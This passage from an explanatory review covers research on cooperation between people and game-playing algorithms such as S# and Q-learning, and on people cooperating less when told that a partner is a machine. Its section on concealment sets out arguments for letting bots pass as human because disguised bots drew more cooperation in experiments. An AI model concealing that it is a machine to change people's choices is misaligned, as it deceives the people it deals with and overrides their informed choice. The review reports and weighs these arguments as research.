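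Two of the entrants, AWESOME and meta, switch between simpler strategies as S++ does, and neither matched Q-learning. In one family of games, two of the simple strategies they draw on performed best of all the entrants, but both switching algorithms failed to settle on the right strategy and did worse. This fits the argument for S++ that the method of choosing between experts matters as much as the experts. Zawadzki and colleagues suggested that better ways of managing a collection of strategies were worth pursuing.

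Their ranking has its own weaknesses. They took most settings from earlier publications without tuning them, and they caution that some algorithms might have done considerably better with other values. Q-learning has only three settings, all easy to choose, whereas GIGA-WoLF's came from an experiment ten times as long that aimed for smooth curves rather than high payoffs. The researchers had no stake in the winner, however, and the two entrants they had introduced to this kind of contest finished behind it.

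The two tournaments rank only the algorithms of 2008 and 2018, and include no language models or deep reinforcement learners. They also paired the algorithms only with other programs. When Crandall and colleagues paired S++ with people, it did not consistently reach cooperation, which led them to give it a way to talk.

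## S#, a learning algorithm that talks, and its trials with people

The first trials of S++ with people allowed no communication, and they provide the baseline for judging what messages add.

### Playing with people in silence

In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) looked for algorithms that could learn within about 100 rounds, which they considered the most that people would sit through. They tested eight learning algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma, each playing a copy of itself. For well over 100 rounds, five of them, including Exp3, earned roughly what random play would. Fictitious play and a model-based reinforcement learner quickly settled on mutual defection. Only S++ reached mutual cooperation within about 100 rounds.

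The researchers then recruited 58 people, nearly all of them graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Each person played four games, each with a different partner: another person, S++, the model-based learner and a program in the style of tit-for-tat. The model-based learner estimates how its partner tends to move after each pair of moves and plays the best reply, apart from occasional random moves. Participants did not know whether a partner was human or how long a game would last. Games lasted between 50 and 57 rounds, and participants earned between $5 and $15 depending on their points.

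The first game was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the second was Chicken. The third, Shapley's game, is a variation on rock, paper, scissors. Its two players average 0.5 points each per round if they take turns winning, and a third of a point if both move at random. The researchers designed the fourth, Chaos, so that the right move would not be obvious.

Against people, S++ earned about as much as other people, and the model-based learner earned less. Two copies of S++ earned more than two people in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chaos. The pair did less well in Chicken, where they sometimes needed more than 50 rounds to settle on the fair outcome. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded that algorithms were starting to match people at this kind of game.

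In 2018, Crandall and colleagues gave a less favourable account of their first user study. This is probably the same experiment, since it has the same two learning algorithms, four games and at least 50 rounds per game. Besides comparing earnings, they counted how often both players cooperated, which S++ and a human partner did in less than 30 per cent of rounds across the four games. People did not cooperate consistently with each other either, so an algorithm could match them without cooperating consistently.

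The researchers needed a definition of mutual cooperation that also applied outside the prisoner's dilemma, so they used the Nash bargaining solution. It maximises the product of the two players' gains over the payoff each could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1. Steady cooperation gives each player a gain of 2, for a product of 4. Taking turns exploiting each other gives each an average gain of 1.5, for a product of 2.25, so steady cooperation is the solution.

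The low rate of cooperation is surprising given the belief threshold. A game that lasts 50 rounds on average has a continuation probability of 0.98, which puts the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma at about 1 per cent. Even a player who thinks only one stranger in fifty is a conditional cooperator should therefore start by cooperating. Participants could not calculate this exactly, because they did not know how long the game would last. They also played each game only once, and people respond much less to a long horizon in their first supergame than after a dozen or more.

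But the threshold allows for only two strategies, so it leaves out another difficulty. Two players who are both willing to cooperate still have to settle on the same pattern of play. S++ makes this harder because it aims for a high payoff at first and may open by defecting every other round. A person who sees those moves cannot tell whether they are an opening bid or exploitation. A message could clarify this, which would help even a player who already has enough trust to cooperate.

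### Turning a strategy into messages

Most learning algorithms don't represent their strategies in a form that would be useful to a person. Basic Q-learning, for example, stores a table of estimated payoffs, and a partner who heard it read out would not learn what outcome the program is aiming for. S++ is an exception because people can understand what each of its experts does. A trigger strategy, for instance, consists of a bargain with a certain degree of fairness and a punishment for breaking it.

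Crandall and colleagues used this structure to build S#, pronounced "S sharp". S# sends messages that describe what its current expert is doing, and uses its partner's messages when choosing an expert. If the game allows no messages, S# is identical to S++.

*Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, an earlier paper by Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015), gives another reason for adding speech. Learning algorithms try out moves at random, which can make them seem irrational or untrustworthy to a person. The researchers expected messages to partly correct that impression.

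Before each round, both players choose messages from a fixed list and send them at the same time. Each then sees the other's messages before moving. The list has 19 entries, according to Crandall and colleagues.

Each expert has its own rules for choosing messages, in the form of a finite-state machine. The program is always in one of a small number of states, and each event in the game moves it to another state and produces a message. The table shows how this works for a trigger strategy that offers a fixed pair of moves, such as mutual cooperation.

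| Event | What S# tells its partner | What S# then does |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy begins | Proposes the bargain and threatens to punish a breach | Plays its part |
| The partner keeps the bargain | Praises the partner | Continues to play its part |
| The partner breaks the bargain without gaining from it | Complains | Expects the partner to return to the bargain |
| The partner breaks the bargain and gains from it | Complains and announces punishment | Begins to punish |
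| The punishment continues | Expresses pleasure at the partner's lower payoffs | Continues to punish |
| The punishment is complete | Forgives the partner and renews the proposal | Plays its part again |

If the partner defects once after mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, S# complains, announces that it will punish, and then defects for two rounds. Without messages, S# would make the same moves, but the partner would have to work out why. A person who sees two unexplained defections might conclude that cooperation is over, but the announcement and the later forgiveness show that the punishment is temporary.

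S# also sends messages when it changes strategy, accepts a partner's proposal, or believes that both players could earn more (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018, *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*). When it rejects a proposal, it explains either that the proposal seems unfair or that it does not trust the partner to carry it out.

The rules refer to bargains, expectations, fairness, punishment and forgiveness, never to the details of a particular game. S# can therefore speak in games its designers did not prepare it for, as long as it has a description of the moves and payoffs.

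S# usually does what it has announced, because the messages come from the expert in control. Unlike the hunters in Aumann's example, it makes no separate decision about whether to lie. But it may later switch to another expert, so its promises don't always hold. A human partner cannot see this design and has to judge the messages by the moves that follow. Fifty rounds give the partner plenty of opportunity to do so, unlike the experiments in which a stranger sends one note before one decision.

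### Acting on a partner's proposal

S++ picks its next expert from those whose potential payoff is at least as high as its aspiration level. S# adds a second condition. If E_cong(t) is the set of experts whose plans match, or are congruent with, the partner's latest proposal, S# chooses in round t from

E(t) = {eⱼ ∈ E_cong(t) : ρⱼ(t) ≥ α(t)}

where ρⱼ is the potential of expert eⱼ and α is the aspiration level, as before. If no expert meets both conditions, S# drops the new one and chooses as S++ would.

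Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma S#'s aspiration level is 3.4 and its partner proposes that both cooperate. The experts that match this proposal have a potential of 3, which is too low, so the proposal doesn't affect S#'s choice. Once the aspiration level falls to 2.9, those experts qualify. So does the expert that offers the lopsided bargain worth 4 to S#, which S++ might well try again. The partner's proposal rules out that expert for S#, leaving it with strategies built around mutual cooperation.

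A proposal therefore cannot make S# accept less than it estimates it can get. It helps S# choose among outcomes that are already good enough, so S# needs fewer rounds of trial and error than S++.

Because S# takes proposals into account, a dishonest partner could exploit it by proposing mutual cooperation before every round and then defecting. S# would accept whenever its aspiration level was 3 or lower, and each time this worked, the partner would earn 5 and S# would earn 0. Crandall and colleagues therefore made S# take proposals into account less often the more its partner has failed to act on them. When S# ignores a proposal, it chooses its expert exactly as S++ does, so a persistent liar ends up facing an algorithm that chooses based on results, though the liar may gain for a while first.

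Speaking honestly also carries a risk, because a partner who knows what S# will do next can exploit that knowledge. S# stops sending messages when its partner repeatedly fails to follow its proposals, which withholds information from someone who may be misusing it. The researchers note that people also use silence to punish others and show displeasure.

Together, these safeguards give a partner some reason to be truthful. Sending a message still carries no direct penalty, but a false one makes the partner's later messages less effective, which matters if the partner wants something from S# in the remaining rounds. A false message has no such consequence in theoretical models with a single message before play.

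### The final study

In 2018, Crandall and colleagues reported three user studies with a total of 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played with each other and with S# in Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a three-move game called the Alternator Game. The computer interface hid the partner's identity. Players could send messages in some conditions but not others, and people had to use the same preset phrases as S#.

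The Alternator Game differs from the other two because the best arrangement for both players is to take turns. In the payoffs given by Oudah and colleagues, one combination of moves pays the first player 100 and the second 40, and another pays them 40 and 100. Players who alternate between the two average 70 each. But the player whose turn it is to get 40 can change moves and get 70 instead, which cuts the partner's payoff from 100 to 35. To accept the 40, a player has to trust that the partner will do the same in the next round.

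| Pair | Mutual cooperation without messages | Mutual cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | Infrequent | About twice as frequent |
| **A person and S#** | Infrequent | About twice as frequent |
| **Two copies of S#** | As frequent as in pairs with a person who could send messages | Far more consistent than in any pair with a person |

Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation across the three games, both between two people and between a person and S#. The gain with S# is the most direct evidence so far that cheap talk from a program can increase its cooperation with people. This evidence also applies to learning algorithms, because apart from its messages, S# is the same learning algorithm that had failed to cooperate consistently with people without them.

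Doubling a low rate does not make cooperation reliable. If the rate without messages was below 30 per cent, as in the first study, doubling it would still leave more than 40 per cent of rounds without mutual cooperation. The doubling is also a combined result from three games that pose different problems, so it does not show how much messages raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma alone.

Players earned more when mutual cooperation was more frequent. The correlation between a player's payoffs and the proportion of rounds with mutual cooperation was 0.909, so differences in cooperation account statistically for about 83 per cent of the variation in payoffs. In these games, measuring cooperation therefore gives much the same results as measuring points, which was not true of the tournament's measures.

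The success of two copies of S# is less surprising, because they share a list of bargains, the meaning of every message and a tendency to do what they announce. A human partner shares only the phrases with S#, so pairing a person with S# is the better test of cooperation with a stranger.

S# sent significantly more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise. Participants nevertheless rated S# and human partners similarly for intelligence, clarity of intentions and the usefulness of their messages. The researchers found no significant difference between how often participants thought S# was human and how often they thought real people were.

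That last result does not show that S# can pass for a person in conversation, because everyone had to choose from a short list of phrases written for the program, which removed most of the clues that would normally reveal a machine. Failing to detect a difference among 66 people is also weaker evidence than showing that the two are equal. The result matters mainly for interpreting the cooperation rates, since many participants who cooperated with S# probably believed they were dealing with a person.

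### A version that could talk but not listen

The final study switched both directions of communication on or off together. Some evidence on speech alone comes from S#-, an early version that sent messages but did not respond to its partner's. Crandall and colleagues tested it in a more complicated setting, the Block Game.

Two players share nine blocks in three shapes and three colours, each with a number on it. They take turns picking until each has three. Three blocks form a valid set if they all have the same colour, all have the same shape, or all differ in both. A valid set earns the sum of its numbers, and an invalid one loses a quarter of that sum.

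Oudah and colleagues expected players to settle on one of a few patterns. The three squares are worth 40 points and the three triangles 10, so players who take turns collecting the squares average 25 each. Players who alternate between the red blocks, worth 23, and the blue blocks, worth 17, average 20. If both players always pick blocks that differ in colour and shape, each gets 18. A player can secure 18 points without the other's help, so accepting the triangles means giving up 8 points in that round, which makes sense only if the player gets the squares in the next.

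Their 2015 study first tested this game without communication, along with a prisoner's dilemma played in a maze. Two players start in opposite corners and race to swap places through a choice of gates. Each gets 16 if both cooperate and 7 if both defect. A player who takes the shortest route while the partner gives way gets 22, and the partner gets 0. Forty-eight people took part: 24 were paired with each other, 12 with a version of S++ for games with several moves per round, and 12 with CFR. CFR (counterfactual regret) is a method from computer poker that computes a strategy by simulated self-play and keeps updating it during the game.

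None of the three kinds of partner (people, S++ and CFR) cooperated consistently with people. In the last few rounds of the 54-round maze game, average payoffs were about 10, compared with the 16 available, and no average came close to 25 in the Block Game. The three partners' payoffs did not clearly differ, so CFR's reliance on regret did not visibly lower its payoffs, perhaps because a method that gives up cooperation loses little when its partners are not cooperating.

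Oudah and colleagues then gave their version of S++ the ability to speak. They report that it learned to collaborate with people consistently in both games, nearly as well as people who could talk to each other. In the Block Game, S#-'s messages likewise raised its payoffs with people substantially.

In this game, spelling out a plan for dividing nine blocks over two rounds would be awkward because it takes several moves to describe. The program instead sent vague messages, such as "Let's cooperate" or "I get the higher payoff", and left the person to work out which blocks they meant. The improvement shows that a message can be useful without specifying a strategy, provided that the partner can fill in the rest.

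These results show that speech alone can help, but they don't show that listening is unnecessary. Crandall and colleagues report that the inability to respond held S#- back. In trials between copies of the algorithm, they also found that sending messages and responding to them each made cooperation easier.

### Quick agreements that last

To explain the effect of talk, the researchers separated starting to cooperate from continuing, since a successful pair has to do both. For the start, they counted the rounds before a pair first cooperated twice in a row. Messages reduced this number both for two people and for a person with S#. This supports the idea that talk helps players settle on a pattern, since a pair that can name the outcome it wants does not have to discover it by trying moves.

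For the second part, they measured loyalty, the proportion of pairs that never left mutual cooperation once they had reached it for two consecutive rounds. S# rarely left, because it has no reason to switch from an expert that keeps meeting its aspiration level. Many people did leave, and almost all of them earned less as a result. Under the punishment described earlier, a defector gains 2 points immediately but is 2 points behind after three rounds, even if S# then forgives and cooperation resumes.

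S#'s loyalty comes from the way it selects experts, not from its messages. The researchers compared this method with others that used the same full set of experts, including Exp3's method of limiting regret and one called EEE, which sometimes explores by picking an expert at random. In trials between programs, S# had the best combination of reaching cooperation quickly and keeping it. A learner that keeps exploring will eventually break a working agreement, and messages cannot fully make up for that.

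The figures for speed and loyalty come from 36 pairings across three games for each combination that involved people, or 12 per game if they were spread evenly. For pairs of programs, the researchers ran 50 trials in each game. The direction of the results is plausible, but the figures for pairings with people are much less precise.

### What honest and loyal people might have achieved

Two copies of S# with messages did much better than two people with messages. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to people leaving established cooperation and to a sizeable share of them breaking some of their promises. The researchers used the games people had played to estimate how often pairs would have cooperated if every player had maintained mutual cooperation once it was established and kept every promise. On this estimate, people could have done nearly as well together as two copies of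 S#.

The estimate assumes that all other behaviour would have stayed the same. In the preprint, the claim was that loyal and honest people "would have performed nearly as well", but the published article has "could have" and adds this assumption.

The change matters because the loyalty rule extends any early success to the end of the game. For example, a pair might cooperate in rounds 9 and 10 of a 50-round game, then stop in round 11 and never resume. Its actual rate of mutual cooperation would be 2 rounds in 50, or 4 per cent. Under the loyalty rule, the pair would cooperate from round 9 to round 50, a rate of 84 per cent.

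Real players would probably have changed their behaviour in other ways. Someone who learned that a partner never leaves an agreement might be more tempted to exploit that loyalty, but the estimate excludes this by assuming everyone is loyal. The estimate could also be too low, since people who saw promises being kept might have agreed sooner. The calculation therefore shows where pairs of people lost their cooperative rounds, but it does not predict what would happen if people tried to behave like S#.

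Talk is only part of the explanation, because messages help most when players then do what they said they would. People had the same phrases as S# and used them to reach agreements faster, but lost much of the benefit by breaking those agreements.

### The same strategy in different words

S# was fairly hostile in the final study, and its threats may have helped it succeed or it may have succeeded despite them. To investigate this, Oudah and colleagues ran a 2018 study of 96 people in which they varied what a program said separately from what it did. Half the participants played with S# and half with EEE#, which can communicate in the same way but uses EEE to choose its experts. EEE is more lenient than S++ and easier to persuade into a bargain that favours its partner.

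Each program appeared in four versions. One followed the advice of Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*: it avoided criticism, gave praise and spoke in terms of the partner's interests. Another belittled its partner and took credit for good results. A third stated facts without emotion or opinion. The fourth, the reverse of S#-, responded to its partner's messages but sent none. Every participant played four games, each with a different version, and did not know whether the partner was a person.

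The researchers measured how often the partner cooperated and how much the program earned. They also asked participants whether they would play with the partner again, which of their four partners they liked best, and how they rated each one on qualities such as trustworthiness and selfishness. Payoffs in a single game don't measure how much people like a partner, which matters because people outside the laboratory can often avoid a partner they dislike.

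The program that best earned both cooperation and goodwill combined S#'s strategy with messages that followed Carnegie's advice and explained what the program was doing. Programs that lacked any one of these features did less well. S#'s original mixture of threats and hostility was therefore probably not the best way for it to speak. The result also confirms that polite messages do not replace a good strategy, since they worked better with S#'s way of choosing experts than with EEE's.

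### How far the results reach

S# was tested with people in five games, which the researchers chose to represent different classes of game. S++ was tested much more broadly against other programs in the tournament. The claim that S# can cooperate with people in games in general rests partly on the assumption that success with programs in many games and with people in a few will carry over to people in the rest. Crandall and colleagues say their results give them "some confidence" that it will, and they call for tests in more scenarios.

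All the games had two players, who could see each other's moves and knew both sets of payoffs. S# uses the payoffs to compute its bargains and the moves to decide whether its partner has broken one. If a partner's move were hidden, or sometimes came out wrong by accident, S# could punish someone who had kept their word. With three or more players, it would also have to decide whom to punish and whose proposal to follow. The researchers name larger groups, imperfect information and payoffs that change from round to round as problems for future work.

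People could send S# only preset phrases that it could already interpret, so the studies did not test whether it could interpret a vague offer, a joke or a conditional promise in someone's own words. Later experiments with language models allowed free conversation.

Several of these studies drew their participants from university communities, and Crandall co-authored all the studies described here that tested S++ and S# with people. These facts alone don't make the doubling of cooperation doubtful, especially since earlier experiments found similar effects when people talked to each other. But we would need an independent trial with a broader group to establish how large the effect of S#'s messages usually is.

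Participants did not know that some of their partners were programs. People may react differently to a promise, a threat or an offer of forgiveness from a machine, so S# might not achieve the same cooperation if participants knew it was a program.

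## What changes when people know their partner is a machine

In other experiments, unlike those with S#, researchers told people when their partner was a machine, and cooperation often fell. This drop is known as the machine penalty. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, calls the penalty a recurrent finding but says that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. The size of the penalty varies with the game, and some experiments showed none.

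### True and false labels

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues paired people with either another person or a bot. They told about half of the participants the truth about which partner they had and lied to the rest. People might cooperate less with a bot because it plays badly or because knowing it is a bot puts them off, and the experiment could not have separated these reasons if the researchers had told everyone the truth.

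The study involved 698 people in the United States and Canada, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each person played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, who was either another participant or S++, the silent version of S#. Participants cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds if their partner was really S++ and in 41 per cent if it was really a person. They cooperated with S++ about ten percentage points less when told it was a bot.

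The article plots the four conditions round by round instead of giving an average for each, but we can make a rough estimate from these figures if we assume the label had the same effect on both kinds of partner.

| | Told that the partner was human | Told that the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was human** | about 46% (170 participants) | about 36% (180 participants) |
| **Partner was S++** | about 51% (160 participants) | about 41% (188 participants) |

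The five-point difference within each column reflects how well S++ plays, because people in that column believe the same thing about their partner. The ten-point difference within each row reflects the label, because the partner is the same. If everyone had been told the truth, the experiment would have produced only the 46 per cent for known humans and the 41 per cent for known bots. S++ would have looked worse than a person at getting people to cooperate, when it was in fact better.

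The advantage of S++ grew during the game, because cooperation with human partners declined while cooperation with S++ held steady. As a result, people at first cooperated less with a partner they knew was a bot than with one they knew was human, but by the end they cooperated about as much with either.

After the game, the researchers asked participants what they had been told about their partner and excluded the ten who answered incorrectly, along with their partners. The remaining participants remembered what they had been told, but some may not have believed it. If so, the effect of believing that a partner is a machine would be larger than ten points.

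### Why experience did not close the gap

The label had no significant effect on people's first move, but it had one in the second and third rounds, even after controlling for the partner's earlier moves. In the second round, its effect was about half as large as the effect of the partner having cooperated in the first. So after the same opening move, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human.

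People cooperated less with supposed bots throughout the 50 rounds, and the statistical analysis found no sign that the gap shrank as they saw how the bot played.

S++ probably helped to maintain the gap. Its aspiration level started at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. It fell in games with people, and fell further when they knew that S++ was a bot, because they then defected more. As the aspiration level drops, S++ becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. People who defect because of the label can therefore make their partner less cooperative, which gives them a better reason to defect. By the end, the disclosed and disguised versions of S++ would have been making different moves even though they used the same algorithm, so the experiment does not show that people stay biased against a machine that treats them well throughout.

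Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried a remedy that needed no deception. They told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot like a human. These participants behaved essentially like those who knew they faced a bot but got no advice. The advice was probably sound, since participants who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (correlation 0.58).

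### Exploiting machines that cooperate

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it. Distrust would lower their estimate of the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator, while a willingness to exploit the machine would make defecting more attractive even if that estimate stayed the same.

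In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations in nine experiments with games played once and without messages. A partner cannot retaliate in such a game, so worry about later rounds cannot explain why a person who expects cooperation defects. The researchers told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, and asked what they expected that partner to do. The AI played the way people had played.

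The games included the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, the stag hunt and a trust game. In the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
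|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants' expectations of human and AI partners did not differ significantly in any game. They cooperated at significantly different rates with people and AIs only in games where a player could gain by defecting on a cooperative partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71 per cent of participants who expected a human partner to cooperate also cooperated, compared with 54 per cent of those who expected an AI partner to cooperate.

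The stag hunt helps rule out another motive, a wish to beat the machine. In this game, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100 but finishes ahead, because the partner gets nothing. Few people were willing to give up 50 points to beat their partner.

In the last experiment, participants relied on a partner's kindness and then decided whether to share the proceeds equally or take everything. Of those who reached this decision, 43 per cent shared when the partner was a person and 22 per cent when it was an AI. Those who took everything felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

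The evidence is strongest in the trust game, where the difference was 41 points. The results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are less certain because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, both results would fall just short of statistical significance. When the researchers repeated the trust game and Chicken with new descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the trust game, but the effect in Chicken was weaker.

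One objection is that taking points from a program hurts nobody, so people have no reason to feel guilty. Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, and these participants still exploited it in the trust game. But the researchers acknowledge that a loss to an institution is not the same as a loss to a particular person.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, addressed this objection by having an early version of ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who received the resulting payoffs. The 2,905 participants in their main experiment also played one-shot games without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56 per cent cooperated if a person made the partner's decision and 49 per cent if ChatGPT made it. People therefore still cooperated less with a machine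 when a person received the machine's payoff, although the seven-point gap was smaller than the 13-point gap in Karpus and colleagues' experiment.

The two studies reach different conclusions about distrust. Dvorak and colleagues' participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4), although ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. They also cooperated less with ChatGPT in the stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator: 70 per cent cooperated with it, against 76 per cent with a person. Karpus and colleagues found the same six-point gap in that game, but with 205 participants they could not distinguish it from chance. Dvorak and colleagues had more statistical power because nearly 2,000 people each made one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT. Asking each person for both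 decisions may have encouraged them to treat the two partners differently. Still, both sets of results are compatible with people modestly distrusting AI as well as being more willing to exploit it.

### Learning algorithms in repeated games

A lack of guilt should matter less in a repeated game that is likely to continue, because exploiting a partner risks losing their later cooperation. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) provide a way to test this in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, where 1,847 online participants each played ten supergames of the prisoner's dilemma and changed partners after each one. The payoffs were 0, 40, 90 and 120 points, the continuation probability was 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85, and participants could not send messages.

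One group played with other people, a second with an algorithm that imitated people, and a third with an algorithm that maximised its own payoff. The researchers told each group truthfully which kind of partner it had.

The imitator starts each supergame by picking someone at random from the group of people who played each other. It then moves as that person did in the same situation. For example, if the person cooperated three times out of four after a particular sequence of moves, the imitator cooperates after that sequence with 75 per cent probability. If the person never encountered the sequence, the imitator considers only the previous round and, if necessary, draws on other people's moves.

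The optimiser is a reinforcement learner that uses an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. It trained against the imitator beforehand and could base each move on both players' moves in the first and previous rounds. At the two lower continuation probabilities it learned never to open with cooperation, and at 0.85 it learned always to do so. It therefore cooperated only where cooperation is risk dominant, without being programmed to follow that rule.

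The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round, leaving out their first three supergames. The belief thresholds follow from the payoffs.

| δ | Belief threshold | With a person | With the imitator | With the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 92% | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 56% | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 14% | 77% | 65% | 57% |

Because the imitator plays much as people do, comparing it with human partners gives the clearest measure of the label's effect. The gap is 15 points at a continuation probability of 0.4, 23 at 0.55 and 11 at 0.85. As expected, it is smallest at 0.85, where players lose the most by exploiting their partner.

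The low figures for the optimiser at 0.4 and 0.55 partly reflect a reasonable response to a partner that never opens with cooperation. That explanation fails at 0.85, where the optimiser always opened with cooperation, yet people cooperated with it in the first round no more often than with the imitator, which opened with cooperation less often.

They also took advantage of its cooperation. At 0.85, people averaged 87 points a round against the optimiser, compared with 70 against each other, while the optimiser averaged 56. The two sides' payoffs differ only when one defects and the other cooperates, which gives the defector 120 points more, so the average gap of 31 points means that people exploited the optimiser in at least about a quarter of the rounds. One likely reason for the optimiser's low score is that it was trained on the behaviour of people who knew they were playing with people,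 but then played with people who knew it was a machine and returned cooperation less often.

As in the 2019 experiment, experience did not remove the penalty. In the first supergame, more than half of participants opened by cooperating, whichever partner they had. The differences between the groups then widened, clearly for the optimiser and less certainly for the imitator.

People still respond to how a partner plays when they are told it is a machine. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025) describes an experiment with pre-programmed partners, some labelled as bots and others as people. After allowing for the label, the odds that a participant would cooperate were about 2.5 times as high with a tit-for-tat partner as with one that moved at random. People can learn that a machine reciprocates and still give it less credit than they would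 give a person.

Blonski and colleagues' result is also harder to interpret because nobody received their algorithms' earnings. The instructions did not mention this, but the researchers, citing earlier work by von Schenk and colleagues, say participants usually assume it. Part of the gap between people and the imitator may therefore come from concern for another person's earnings rather than an aversion to machines.

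### Machines that can talk

Anwar and Georgalos describe the penalty as clearest in one-shot games without communication. But in the results reported here, repetition alone does not seem to make much difference. The penalty was 7 and 13 points in the two one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and between about 10 and 23 points in the repeated ones, though these comparisons are rough because the payoffs and participants differed. Communication seems to matter more, since Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty in a repeated game once people could talk to a language model.

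However, talk does not remove the penalty for every machine. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 students in China play ten one-shot rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Before moving, the players exchanged messages in their own words, two each. The machine partners ran on GPT-4, with instructions to be selfish, cooperative or fair. "Fair" meant balancing their own interests with the common good while slightly favouring themselves.

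Students who knew their partner was a machine cooperated with the fair agents about as often as students cooperated with each other. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents and, more surprisingly, with the cooperative ones. All three kinds of agent frequently got students to agree to cooperate, but students broke their promises to machines more often than their promises to people. They kept more of their promises to fair agents than to the other two kinds.

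The cooperative agents consistently kept their promises, while the fair agents sometimes broke them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents came closer to human reciprocity, in which people are willing to cooperate but stop if others do not. A simpler explanation is that, over ten rounds, students could learn that the cooperative agents never defected and that exploiting them was safe, but could not be so sure about the fair agents. This would fit with Karpus and colleagues' finding that people take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. The study's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the three kinds of agent differed in more than how often they broke promises.

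Larger groups may be another exception. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when people receive only anonymous feedback about their group as a whole, the group's behaviour predicts cooperation but its members' labels do not. This is plausible because someone who sees only a total cannot tell what the machine contributed.

### Arguments for and against concealment

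Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' results give designers a reason to hide that a bot is a bot. People cooperated more with a disguised S++ than with a known human, and advising them to treat a disclosed bot like a person did not help. The researchers compare concealment to blind auditions, where musicians play behind a screen so that their identity cannot influence the jury. People accept this concealment because it leads to better decisions.

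They also point out that, unlike a blind audition, which makes hiring fairer as well as better, a hidden bot gains efficiency at some cost to people's autonomy and dignity. In their view, the people who deal with bots must decide whether to accept that tradeoff. But a bot cannot ask a partner for permission to pass as human without revealing what it is, so people would have to agree in advance on a general policy that allowed such deception in certain situations.

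The strongest reason for disclosure is that concealment works by getting people to do what they would not do if they knew their partner was a machine. In a repeated game, one could defend concealment by arguing that people benefit, since those who cooperated more with S++ also tended to earn more. This defence does not apply to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more and the disguise leads people to give up money they would otherwise have kept.

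Concealment could also harm people who are not using bots. Karpus and colleagues warn that if people can no longer tell whether a partner is human, they may start treating other humans as they treat machines. This would matter because people in the 2019 experiment cooperated less with human partners they thought were bots.

Dvorak and colleagues found no such harm in the short run. Participants who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had made their partner's decision behaved as if they were dealing with a person, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. This suggests that a designer could get much of the benefit by saying nothing, without falsely claiming that the bot is human. But these were one-shot games without feedback, and people might become more suspicious as they learn how common hidden machines are. Secrecy may also lead people to use machines more often. Participants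 handed 41 per cent of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partner would not find out, compared with 38 per cent when the partner would.

Dvorak and colleagues conclude that transparency rules, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, need support from measures that build trust, such as rigorous independent testing. Such measures would help if people don't cooperate because they distrust machines, but could reduce cooperation if people already expect machines to cooperate and want to exploit them. Karpus and colleagues warn that publicity about machines being benevolent by default could encourage people to take advantage of them. It would be more useful to assure people that the machine returns cooperation and responds to defection.

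The case for hiding a machine's identity is weakest if disclosure does no harm. Wang and colleagues' fair agents matched human partners when the agents were labelled as machines, and the key results were the same when the researchers withheld the label.

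## Q-learning programs and people in the same prisoner's dilemmas

When a person plays with a machine, how often they cooperate depends on both players and on what the person thinks of machines. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing pairs of Q-learning programs with pairs of people in twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Crandall and colleagues' tournament, Q-learning had ranked low in the shorter games and higher in the longest. People cooperated more than the standard Q-learning programs in all twelve versions of the dilemma, but programs that explored for much longer cooperated more than people in two.

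### One step of Q-learning

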